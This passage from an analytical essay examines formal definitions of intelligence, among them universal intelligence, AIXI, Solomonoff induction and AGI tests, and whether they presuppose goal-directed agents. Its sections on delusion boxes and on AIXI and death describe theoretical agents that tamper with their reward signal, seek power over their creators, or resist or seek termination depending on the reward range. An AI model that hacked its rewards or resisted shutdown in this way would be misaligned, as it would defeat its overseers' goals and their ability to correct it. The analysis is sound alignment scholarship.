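A score above 0 implies that the system's actions depend on the rewards it receives, but only if the weights are symmetric. Alexander and Hutter point out that one could choose a language in which a single simple environment dominates the sum and gives every policy a reward of 1, so that every policy would have a positive score. A high score therefore has to mean a score higher than any policy could get while ignoring rewards.

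They also consider using the absolute value |Υ| as the measure of intelligence, which would rank the dual as high as the original. Answering every question wrong in a true-false test is as hard as answering every question right. They quote Socrates in Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, who says that an ignorant person who wants to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, while someone who knows the truth can lie every time. They regard both measures as equally valid, with Υ measuring performance and |Υ| measuring the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

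They note that |Υ| fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, better than Υ does. Under Υ, a system that seeks punishment cannot be highly intelligent, however capable it is. But |Υ| fixes this only for systems that aim for one extreme of the reward signal. A skilful system whose goal is unrelated to the signal still scores 0.

Inspecting the policy itself does not always reveal whether its score is positive or negative either. Alexander and Hutter construct a symmetric language for which no program can determine this for every policy. The environment that dominates the score lets the agent submit a program and in the end rewards the agent only if that program stops running. No general method can determine which programs stop. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether every symmetric language has this problem.

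### Whose goal the reward is

Defenders of the definition can reply to step 2 that the reward is part of the environment. On this view, a high score shows that a system can serve whatever goal the environment rewards, not that it has any particular goal of its own.

Υ takes no account of what the system wants, unlike some of the psychological definitions that Legg and Hutter started from. Robert Sternberg, for example, defined intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life", which for one person may be good grades and for another a career in basketball. *From AGI to ASI* illustrates this difference in its description of AIXI, where the reward function, like the environment, is unknown at the start. AIXI assigns some probability to every computable reward function, more to simpler ones, and has to learn which one applies.

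The reply is correct about the content of the goal. The seeker in the example has no preference between 0 and 1, and would pursue whichever one was rewarded. Legg and Hutter also concede that a framework with a separate goal system would be more accurate, which supports the reply. In such a framework, an engineer could replace a goal system that rewards winning at chess with one that rewards proving theorems, without changing the agent. The goal system would specify the goal, and a high score would mean that the agent works well with many different goal systems.

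However, the disposition to follow rewards would still be in the agent. The avoider would work against any goal system an engineer connected it to. A high scorer therefore does have one constant tendency, to do what brings reward, and this could matter more than the content of any particular goal. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, maximizing reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. The reply therefore shows only that we can't tell from the score what the system will be working on, not that a high scorer would be harmless.

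The word *rewarded* in the reply also matters. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that the mathematical results on when goals can be expressed this way typically assume that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The theory of universal intelligence does not make this assumption, so those results do not establish that a high-scoring system could serve every goal somebody might have.

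### Block's table of stored answers

In the Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and tries to tell it from a human. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of prepared ones. Legg and Hutter accept that this machine, though far too large to build, is a worrying case and that someone could challenge their measure in the same way. They answer that their approach is "unabashedly functional", meaning that they judge a system by what it does, not how it works. They respond similarly to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. In their view, understanding matters only if it measurably affects performance.

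The seeker is a small lookup table with three entries: play 0 first; if this brings 1/2, play 0 from then on; if it brings nothing, play 1 from then on. Nothing in the table represents the future or compares possible outcomes, but the seeker gets the best possible score in its two environments. Larger tests need much larger tables. If there are three possible perceptions in each cycle, such as cold, warm and hot, the table needs 3⁴⁰ entries, or about 12 billion billion, for the 40th action alone.

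This creates a problem for the stronger reading of step 2. Whether a system is goal-directed depends on how it selects its actions, but Legg and Hutter reply to Block that Υ does not depend on this. A high score therefore can't make a system goal-directed by definition. At most, it makes the system an agent in the intermediate sense used in *Feedback is central to agency*, meaning that its behaviour depends on the consequences of its earlier actions. The table qualifies because its later actions depend on the rewards from its earlier ones.

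A critic might plausibly object that nobody could fill in a table of that size without first working out what each action leads to, and that any machine small enough to build would have to do some of this work itself. Some of Legg and Hutter's examples lend some support to this objection. In one, the environment gives a reward only if the agent does the opposite of what it did in the previous cycle. An agent can find this pattern by keeping statistics on the last two cycles, but not by keeping them on single actions. The longer memory does not help in the slide game, where an agent has to look two rewards ahead before it chooses to climb. Each of these improvements generally raises the score, and looking ahead is a simple form of planning.

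However, the objection is about how machines of a realistic size reach high scores, which engineers can investigate by examining the machines. If a writer on risk argued that highly capable systems will probably plan because a machine of realistic size can't become so capable any other way, the conclusion would be based on evidence about machines, and step 5 of the charge would not apply.

A low score is not a reliable sign that a system lacks goals either. People clearly have goals, but Legg and Hutter suspect that a human's universal intelligence may not be very high compared with that of some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in information from the human senses. If the person at the keyboard does collect a lot of reward, her score would be the same whether she wanted the reward, wanted to please the experimenter, or simply enjoyed puzzles.

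### Universal agents that pursue something else

AIXI's formula combines a method of prediction with a sum of rewards. Several researchers have kept the prediction and replaced the rewards. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compare four versions of one ideal agent modelled on AIXI. The versions differ only in their utility function, which rates how good a history is, and in how much weight they give to different times in the future.

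To see how these versions behave, Ring and Orseau add a "delusion box" to the environment, meaning any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. A real-world example would be a robot that reprogrammed the hardware that issues its rewards.

| Version | What counts as success | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Receiving reward | Sets its reward to the maximum |
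| Goal-seeking | Observing that the goal has been achieved | Shows itself the right observations if this is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently, since its own output teaches it little |

The reward-seeking version starts using the box, at the latest, once the probability it assigns to the box's existence exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the reward per cycle it would expect without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking version applies to one that already knows the true environment, and they expect a version that has to learn the environment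 to behave similarly.

The comparison shows that even ideal prediction and planning do not determine a system's goal. Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent considers only the two environments in the earlier example. After the first cycle it has nothing left to learn, so both actions are equally good by its standard. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the first option in alphabetical order, so this one would play 0 forever and average 0.5. It would know everything about its situation and score the same as the constant player, which ignores its rewards. A low Υ score therefore does not prove that a system predicts or plans badly, because the system may be pursuing a different goal.

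The delusion box also shows a limit to the reply that a high-scoring agent can serve any goal it is rewarded for. The reward-seeking version of the agent serves that goal only while it cannot alter the reward signal. Legg and Hutter foresaw this danger when they suggested a separate goal system. But Υ counts whatever reward arrives, so in an environment with a delusion box, the agent could earn close to the maximum reward while the people who designed the task got nothing they wanted.

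Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes the knowledge-seeking agent as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". It acts, as AIXI does, but needs no external rewards. Its goal is to explore its world completely and in the best possible way. Orseau proves that the agent becomes optimal in the long run for certain ways of weighting the future.

The more recent *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the most general treatment. It covers all the earlier alternatives, including the knowledge-seeking agents, and proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. "Continuous" means, roughly, that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference to the utility. Some goals fail this condition. For example, if the goal is to press a button as late as possible but still press it eventually, there is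 no best policy, because waiting one more cycle is always better. Part of the motivation is AI alignment, where it may be useful to let the user specify the utility function separately from the rest of the agent.

This line of work shows that the method of prediction does not require reward to be the agent's goal. It does not show that intelligence can exist without goals, because all these agents still pursue something. A critic who thinks the theory presupposes goal-directed agents will find many examples in it.

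### AIXI and its own termination

Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to share some intermediate goals, including survival. But AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, might not always try to avoid being switched off. In his 2012 survey, Hutter guessed that this would depend on its upbringing. AIXI would probably kill itself if it had learned to expect "heaven", meaning maximal reward forever, and probably not if it had learned to expect "hell".

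Some of the programs AIXI uses for prediction may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next perception can add up to less than 1, such as 0.9. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death, after which the agent perceives nothing and does nothing. They prove that an agent that maximizes reward treats death in this sense exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0.

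The value of death thus stays at 0 even if someone shifts all the other rewards up or down. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but it does make a difference if the agent can leave the game. In Alexander and Hutter's comparison to slot machines, a player should never walk away from a machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, and should immediately walk away from one that always pays between −1 and 0.

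*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which the effect can be calculated. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A dangerous action gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the safe policy is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so an agent that maximizes reward will choose the dangerous action.

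Martin and colleagues prove the general result for AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards cannot be negative, AIμ avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They write that the range of rewards in a sense sets the strength of the agent's drive for self-preservation. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

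AIμ's behavior toward death is not a safe guide to AIXI's, because AIXI has to learn what its environment is like. Whenever AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, because only death could prove otherwise, and death would end its learning. Over time, its estimate of the probability of dying on its actual path goes to zero, even if the danger is real. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it never jumps.

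Ring and Orseau reach a more definite conclusion with rewards between 0 and 1. They let the environment rewrite the agent's program and again provide a delusion box. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its program intact, because the box will supply the maximum reward as long as the agent can use it. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to survive, but survival alone does not achieve its goal, because an agent can stay intact without learning anything.

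Hutter later co-wrote *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which questions the interpretation behind the 2016 theorems and reports no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may have failed to predict what comes next, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance. Legg and Hutter's measure uses rewards between 0 and 1, so a permanent reward of 0 is the worst possible outcome. If someone used this theory to argue that the most intelligent possible system would resist being switched off, the argument would depend partly on that choice of reward range.

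## Definitions of intelligence that do not require an acting agent

Universal intelligence fits step 1 of the charge as long as "agent" has its minimal meaning. But step 1 is about the leading definitions of intelligence in general, and several of these apply to systems that only predict or answer questions. One of them belongs to the same theory as AIXI. When Legg and Hutter surveyed other tests of machine intelligence, they included a small table, which they admit glosses over some technicalities:

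| | Universal agent | Universal test |
|---|---|---|
| Passive environment | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active environment | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

A system's outputs may affect what it observes next in an active environment, but not in a passive one. The heading "universal agent" also covers Solomonoff induction, which only predicts.

### Prediction and compression

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, predicts a sequence of symbols that someone reveals one at a time. Before each new symbol, the predictor considers every program that would print the sequence so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). To get the probability of a possible next symbol, it adds up the weights of the programs that would print that symbol next, and divides by the weight of all the programs that fit so far. If x is the sequence so far,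 b is a possible next symbol and U is the computer that runs the programs, then:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)},\qquad \Pr(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose only two programs fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. One adds 2 each time and is 10 bits long, and the other calculates a polynomial that continues with 58 and is 20 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the predictor gives 10 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent, and 58 the remainder. If the next number is 58, the predictor discards the shorter program and uses the polynomial from then on.

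Unlike AIXI's formula, the formula for Solomonoff prediction contains no actions or rewards. The predictor has no actions to choose between, because its predictions do not affect how the sequence continues.

José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test applies the same idea to letter series like those in IQ tests. One item, rated at complexity 9, runs a, d, g, j, and the answer is m, three letters after j. Another, rated at 12, runs a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g, because two series alternate: a, z, y, x goes backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, g goes forwards two letters at a time. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the C-Test uses Levin's Kt complexity, a computable variant that also accounts for a program's running time. Every item has one explanation much simpler than any other, which makes the right answer unambiguous.

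Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried the C-Test on people, with results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable. In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism is that the C-Test is static and limited to passive environments.

They describe AIXI as a generalization of Solomonoff induction from passive to active environments. The agent-environment loop therefore adds to a theory that already covered prediction, and someone who wanted a formal definition of intelligence could use the first row of the table alone. The second row also doesn't simply include the first. The avoider in the earlier example learns the same thing as the seeker but scores far below it, although a measure of prediction could give them equal scores.

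Text compression is another passive measure. Mahoney proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in little space. A program that gives the correct next character a probability of p can encode that character in about log₂(1/p) bits. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English text and people needed about 1, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.5 for the correct character. Hutter launched a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, reasoning that a program can do this very well only if it has a good model of both English and the world.

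A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could identify the probable replies at each point in a conversation. A machine fails the Turing test when it gives a reply that would be improbable for a human, so this program would have the knowledge needed to pass. To make it converse, an engineer would only have to add a rule that sends one of the probable replies.

Legg and Hutter doubt that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They also point out that a young child knows a lot about how to interact with the world, and that little of this knowledge would help compress an encyclopedia. Both points suggest that compression captures only part of intelligence, but neither shows that the part it captures requires an agent.

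### Tests of mental abilities

Lewis Terman, who developed an English version of the first modern intelligence test, defined intelligence as the ability "to carry on abstract thinking". His test required children to give answers, but his definition doesn't require any output, because a person can think abstractly in silence. Legg and Hutter object that this definition merely shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking.

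In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter find this less facetious than it sounds, because intelligence affects many kinds of performance but isn't the ability to do any one of them. Most standard tests are static, so a system can be intelligent by Boring's definition without a loop of action and feedback between it and an environment.

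*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent definition of this kind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, it adapts tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities. It divides intelligence into ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each area contributes up to 10 per cent to an AGI score, and 100 per cent means AGI. The score excludes physical skills because it is meant to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

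Most of these tests only require an answer, even the one for planning, which contributes 1 per cent. In its example, the system must plan a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, where a travel day counts towards the stay in both cities. It has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and only London has direct flights to both of the other cities. The solution is to start in Reykjavik, fly to London on day 7 and reach Bucharest on day 10. The solver plans the trip only to answer the question and need not want to travel.

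The clearest exception is the adaptation test, which also contributes 1 per cent. The test-taker sorts cards and has to work out an unstated rule from being told after each card whether the choice was right. A few other items, such as natural conversation and remembering a user's corrections, involve some exchange but make up a small part of the score. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, got full marks for planning and none for adaptation, so a system can pass one of these tests without passing the other.

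Hendrycks and colleagues also define several other types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One of them, "Self-Sustaining AI", can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. These abilities resemble the intermediate goals in the instrumental convergence thesis. The definitions leave open whether an AGI can do these things.

Critics of ability tests have mostly objected to features other than the lack of an acting agent. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) writes that the test by Hendrycks and colleagues treats intelligence as a flat checklist on which systems "are tested once and scored". Because the areas have equal weight, an AI that got 90 per cent for speed and nothing for storing memories would earn 9 points towards AGI from those two areas, although a system that retains nothing new may not be generally intelligent. Hendrycks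 and colleagues accept that a high total can hide such a weakness and recommend reporting the scores for each area. Legg and Hutter object that a collection of special-purpose programs for number series, analogies and shapes might get a respectable score on a human IQ test and be nearly useless for anything else. Broader tests could fix this without turning the system into an agent.

### Learning efficiency and adaptation

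AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how well a system learns rather than what it can already do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives his 2019 definition as "the efficiency of acquiring skill on novel tasks". If two systems end up equally good at a new puzzle, the one that needed fewer examples counts as more intelligent. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply this definition. The original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the system has to apply the rule to another grid. The system produces an answer, but every system gets the same examples. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments instead.

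A system may also acquire a skill by receiving rewards for its own attempts, so Chollet's definition is compatible with the agent-environment loop but doesn't require it. People, for example, learn some skills from their own mistakes and others by watching somebody else.

Aguilera Briones compares Chollet's approach with an ability test and a scale of performance, and concludes: "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." He sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. His categories include task performance, economic substitution, a psychometric profile and learning efficiency, but not the pursuit of a system's own goals. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and acknowledges that others still need to check his method. Even so, his list makes it hard to argue that definitions of AGI generally include agency.

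Pei Wang's definition comes closer to requiring a feedback loop between agent and environment. In 1995 he defined intelligence as the ability of "an information processing agent" to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. Chen, who reviews six definitions of intelligence, discusses environmental adaptation under the heading of the relationship between agent and environment. But a system can adapt without changing what it adapts to. A weather model with limited data and computing time can improve as new measurements come in, though its forecasts have no effect on the weather. Wang's sentence alone doesn't settle whether this counts as adapting to an environment. If it does, the definition needs an agent only in the minimal sense. If the system must cope with its surroundings by changing them or its position in them, the definition needs feedback as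 well.

Legg and Hutter object to another part of Wang's definition, the requirement of insufficient resources. They think that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent merely because they had sufficient resources.

### Levels of AGI and a 2026 successor

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". Its co-authors include Shane Legg, who also co-wrote the definition of universal intelligence. The levels depend on performance (how well a system does tasks) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman"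 if it outperforms all humans. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is a "Virtuoso" narrow system.

The framework also has separate levels of autonomy. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy, like risk, as a consideration that arises when someone deploys a system. Two of their six principles, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, are to focus on capabilities rather than processes and on potential rather than deployment. A company could therefore use the same "Expert" system to answer questions or to work for days on its own, and its level would stay the same. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds that the ability to interact physically makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for generality.

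Some definitions of AGI include autonomy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) quotes an early description of AGI that includes "autonomous self-control" along with problem solving and learning. The description comes from a book whose title Legg suggested. The history of the term therefore provides some of the support for step 1.

Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, follow up "Levels of AGI" with a list of ten faculties they consider important for general intelligence. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They plan to test each faculty with its own set of tasks and compare the system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary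 school.

This list involves acting more than the test by Hendrycks and colleagues does. "Generation" includes using a computer or controlling a robot, as well as writing text. Learning includes learning by watching others, but also reinforcement learning, which depends on the consequences of actions. Executive functions are abilities that support goal-directed behaviour, such as planning and resisting distractions. A system that could do none of this would have a serious gap in its profile.

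Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its abilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). They leave propensities, such as willingness to take risks and alignment with human values, to other studies. They also note that producing good outputs is at least partly separate from deciding which output to produce. Their list of abilities therefore requires that a system can behave in a goal-directed way when a task calls for it, but not that it pursues goals when nobody has given it a task.

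### Why Chen finds prediction insufficient

Chen compares six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward optimization, adaptation to the environment, learning efficiency, and predictive ability. He judges them by Carnap's four criteria, which are similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. He wants a definition under which "more intelligent" means the same thing whether one compares two people, two machines, or a person and a machine.

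Chen finds that defining intelligence as predictive ability explains a lot and is practical to test, but doesn't adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and benefits. For example, two people might both correctly expect rain, but only one takes an umbrella. The other gets soaked, though she dislikes getting wet. They predicted equally well, but most people would hesitate to say that they handled the situation equally intelligently.

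Chen therefore proposes the "Extended Predictive Hypothesis", which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions, which he calls "gainability". This brings him closer to Legg and Hutter, who say that success in the real world takes more than being an insightful spectator. It also brings back some standard of success, since nobody can benefit unless some outcomes are better for them than others. Comfort is the obvious standard for the people in the rain, but someone would have to supply one for a weather model, as someone had to supply a reward for the thermostat.

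Chen writes about "AI agents" throughout to set aside an objection from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that AI cannot be truly intelligent without a body. Chen considers systems that already have human-like perception and movement, and he stresses that this assumption concerns only those abilities, "not intelligence itself". His use of "agents" is therefore not evidence that he thinks intelligence requires agency.

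Acting can also help a system learn. Someone who only watches a barometer learns that the needle falls before rain. Pushing the needle down and seeing that the sky stays clear would show that the needle doesn't cause the rain. This is a good reason to value systems that can intervene in their surroundings, although a spectator might learn the same thing from a record of someone else's experiment. It also supports Legg and Hutter's preference for active environments if the aim is to measure success in the world. It doesn't follow that the spectator has no intelligence, or that "intelligence" must be a single quantity.

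Carnap, whose method Chen adopts, found that scholars who argued about "probability" were talking about two different concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. According to Chen, Carnap thought that no broader concept covered both, so writers had to say which they meant. Predicting well and doing well may be a similar pair. Chen hopes to combine them in one definition, but the umbrella example shows that a person can predict well without doing well.

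### Whether answering is already acting

A defender of step 1 could reply that all these tests do contain an agent, because the system has to give an answer, answering is an action, and the tester or the next question serves as the environment. On this view, the C-Test is a trivial case of the agent-environment loop.

This reply combines three conditions that can occur separately. A pupil who takes an exam on paper produces outputs, but the questions on the second page are the same whatever she writes on the first. In some computerized exams, a right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one. The pupil's outputs then affect her later inputs, which is feedback even if she just answers each question as well as she can. Another pupil might choose her outputs for their effects, getting the first few questions wrong on purpose because she expects easier ones to follow.

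A pupil may also choose her written answers for their effects, such as a good mark, but the exam doesn't require her to.

The same distinction applies to forecasts. An economist who predicts in a sealed letter that a bank will fail has produced an output. If she publishes the forecast, customers may withdraw their money, and her forecast will then have helped cause the news she reads the next day. In a third case, she chooses the forecast for its effect, because publishing it will make the bank fail. Her skill at reading the bank's accounts could be the same in all three cases.

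Legg and Hutter don't think answering is enough to make an environment active either. They criticize a test by W. D. Smith in which a system answers a problem, receives a score and may try again before it moves on to the next problem. They call the test's environments passive despite the answers and feedback, and this test prompted their remark about the insightful spectator. If every answer made an environment active, they would have no reason to prefer universal intelligence to the C-Test on this ground.

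They write that practically all definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with "an external environment, problem or situation", but they use the word "environments" for environments, situations, tasks and problems alike. A letter series is a problem, so it counts as an environment, although the letters never respond to the person solving it. The definitions therefore agree that the individual has something to deal with, but this doesn't show that most of them include a loop of action and response.

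Step 1 is therefore close to true of definitions in general only if anything that produces an output counts as an agent. Fewer definitions require feedback than require an output. None in the following table clearly requires a system to pursue its own goals by choosing outputs for their effects. The equation for universal intelligence doesn't either, since a system that looks up stored answers could score as high as one that plans.

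| Definition or measure | Output | Feedback | Choice for effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Yes, probabilities | No | No |
| C-Test | Yes | No | No |
| Text compression | Yes | No | No |
| AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | In a few items | No |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| "Levels of AGI" | Yes | Depends on the tasks | No, autonomy is separate |
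| Ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | Yes | For some abilities | As an ability, not a tendency |
| Wang's adaptation | Yes | Unclear | Not stated |
| Chen's extended prediction | Yes | Usually, to gain a benefit | Suggested by "benefit" |
| Universal intelligence | Yes | Yes, at least through reward | Only in the surrounding text |

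## When defining an agent as an intelligent entity is circular

Step 3 of the charge involves two definitions:

- An agent is an intelligent entity.
- Intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Defining an agent as an intelligent entity is circular if intelligence is defined as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Putting the second definition into the first gives "an agent is an entity with an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments", which uses the word it is supposed to explain. To apply the definition, one would already have to know which entities are agents.

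If an agent is defined as an intelligent entity, and intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the definitions are circular. They still exclude some things, such as a rock, which has no such ability. But they don't determine whether a program that collects plenty of reward in many environments is an agent. If we assume it is one, its success counts as intelligence, so it meets the definition of an agent. If we assume it isn't, its success doesn't count as intelligence, so it doesn't meet the definition. Both assumptions are consistent with the definitions.

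Only the second definition comes from Legg and Hutter. Their formal version defines universal intelligence in terms of policies, environments, rewards and complexity. A policy π is a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and its definition doesn't mention intelligence. We can therefore define a policy first, then its value in one environment, and then universal intelligence. The circularity arises when someone adds the first definition, which defines an agent as an intelligent entity.

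Chen comes close to defining agents as intelligent entities, since he uses "AI agents" for systems with "motor and cognitive abilities comparable to those of humans". If he then defined intelligence as an ability of AI agents, the definition would be circular. His actual definition avoids this because it refers to predictions and their benefits instead.

### Repairing the definition with a threshold

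One could use the formula to remove the circularity from the first definition by defining an agent as anything whose universal intelligence is above some threshold. This works because every policy has a score, whether or not it counts as an agent in this narrower sense.

However, the threshold misclassifies some systems because it tests how successful a system is in general, while goal-directedness depends on how the system selects its actions. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 in the earlier game, where either 0 or 1 is rewarded. The seeker averages 0.75 and so counts as an agent, although it is a lookup table with three entries. The knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses its actions to learn from them, averages 0.5 and doesn't count. Deep Blue scores very low on the full measure, so it would fail almost any threshold.

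Whether a policy counts as an agent also depends on the programming language used to measure the complexity of environments. In the earlier example with a 3-bit and a 5-bit program, the policy that starts left and switches if unpaid scores 9/64, and the one that starts right scores 6/64. With a threshold of 8/64, only the first is an agent. In a language that swaps the two program lengths, the scores also swap, so only the second is an agent, although neither policy has changed.

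Even before choosing a language, someone has to specify which part of the world is π and which signals are its actions and rewards. Suppose an engineer connects the seeker to a faulty sensor that reports a reward exactly when there was none. If the system is only the program, it is still the seeker and scores 0.75. If the system includes the sensor, it drops rewarded actions and repeats unrewarded ones, so it is the avoider and scores 0.25. With a threshold of 0.6, the same equipment counts as an agent only if the sensor is left out of the system.

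Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give less artificial cases. The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program that uses a neural network, the boundary might enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's result that important quantities, including the optimal policy, depend on where the boundary is drawn.

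### Critics of the fixed boundary

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas argue that a fixed boundary between agent and environment determines in advance which kinds of interaction are possible. A definition that assumes this boundary therefore leaves out the processes through which a system becomes distinct from its surroundings and acquires goals. These processes can be gradual, and Weinbaum and Veitas think they may involve a kind of intelligence. In their view, general intelligence begins with identifying the problem to be solved.

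They also argue that no "universal goal" could replace a given starting goal, because any series of actions that serves some goals will harm others. This is true of a single series of actions, but universal intelligence tests a policy in one environment at a time, so the seeker can choose 0 where 0 is rewarded and 1 where 1 is rewarded.

They also object that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose responses the agent can't infer without knowing their goals. This objection seems too strong, because a program that plays chess against the agent is a computable environment and can change its play in response to the agent's moves. The measure does exclude opponents that no computer could run, such as a second AIXI.

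Weinbaum and Veitas want to ask what it means to become intelligent instead of what it means to be intelligent. They concede that one can never speak clearly of the resulting concept. Their criticism of the boundary can still be right, but their criticism isn't that the definition is circular, because a definition can assume a boundary without using the word "intelligent" to draw it.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) objects to separating software from hardware, which he calls "computational dualism" after Descartes' view that mind and body are different substances. A program's behavior depends on the machine that interprets it. If f₁ is the program, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the program pursues goals, then the program's success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)). Bennett concludes that a claim about f₁ alone is subjective.

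His main example is AIXI, which has the highest universal intelligence only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure, meaning the same imaginary computer for determining the lengths of programs. The choice of machine makes little difference to a system that only predicts, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but it can make a large difference to a system that acts. For example, if AIXI's reference machine gives great weight to a program in which going right leads to zero reward forever, AIXI may never go right and so never discover that the program is wrong.

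Bennett tries to describe intelligence without an agent. He starts from the possible states of the environment and treats a statement as the set of states in which it is true. A finite vocabulary of such statements is an "abstraction layer", which he compares to a window onto part of the environment, such as one particular computer. A task consists of inputs and correct outputs, and a policy limits which outputs may follow. If several policies fit the examples, his learner picks the "weakest", the one that rules out the least. For example, a child who has only seen white swans would do better to assume that swans can be any colour than that they are all white, unless the task requires the narrower rule.

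This removes the line between agent and environment but still requires similar choices. Someone has to choose the abstraction layer and specify which outputs are correct, and Bennett calls the second choice arbitrary. His upper limit on intelligence applies only within a fixed abstraction layer.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also put the agent inside the environment, but keep a formal measure of its success. They first let the two share storage, so that the environment can change the agent's program. They then let the environment perform all of the agent's computations. At every step, it produces the next version of the agent. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, gives the resulting value as:

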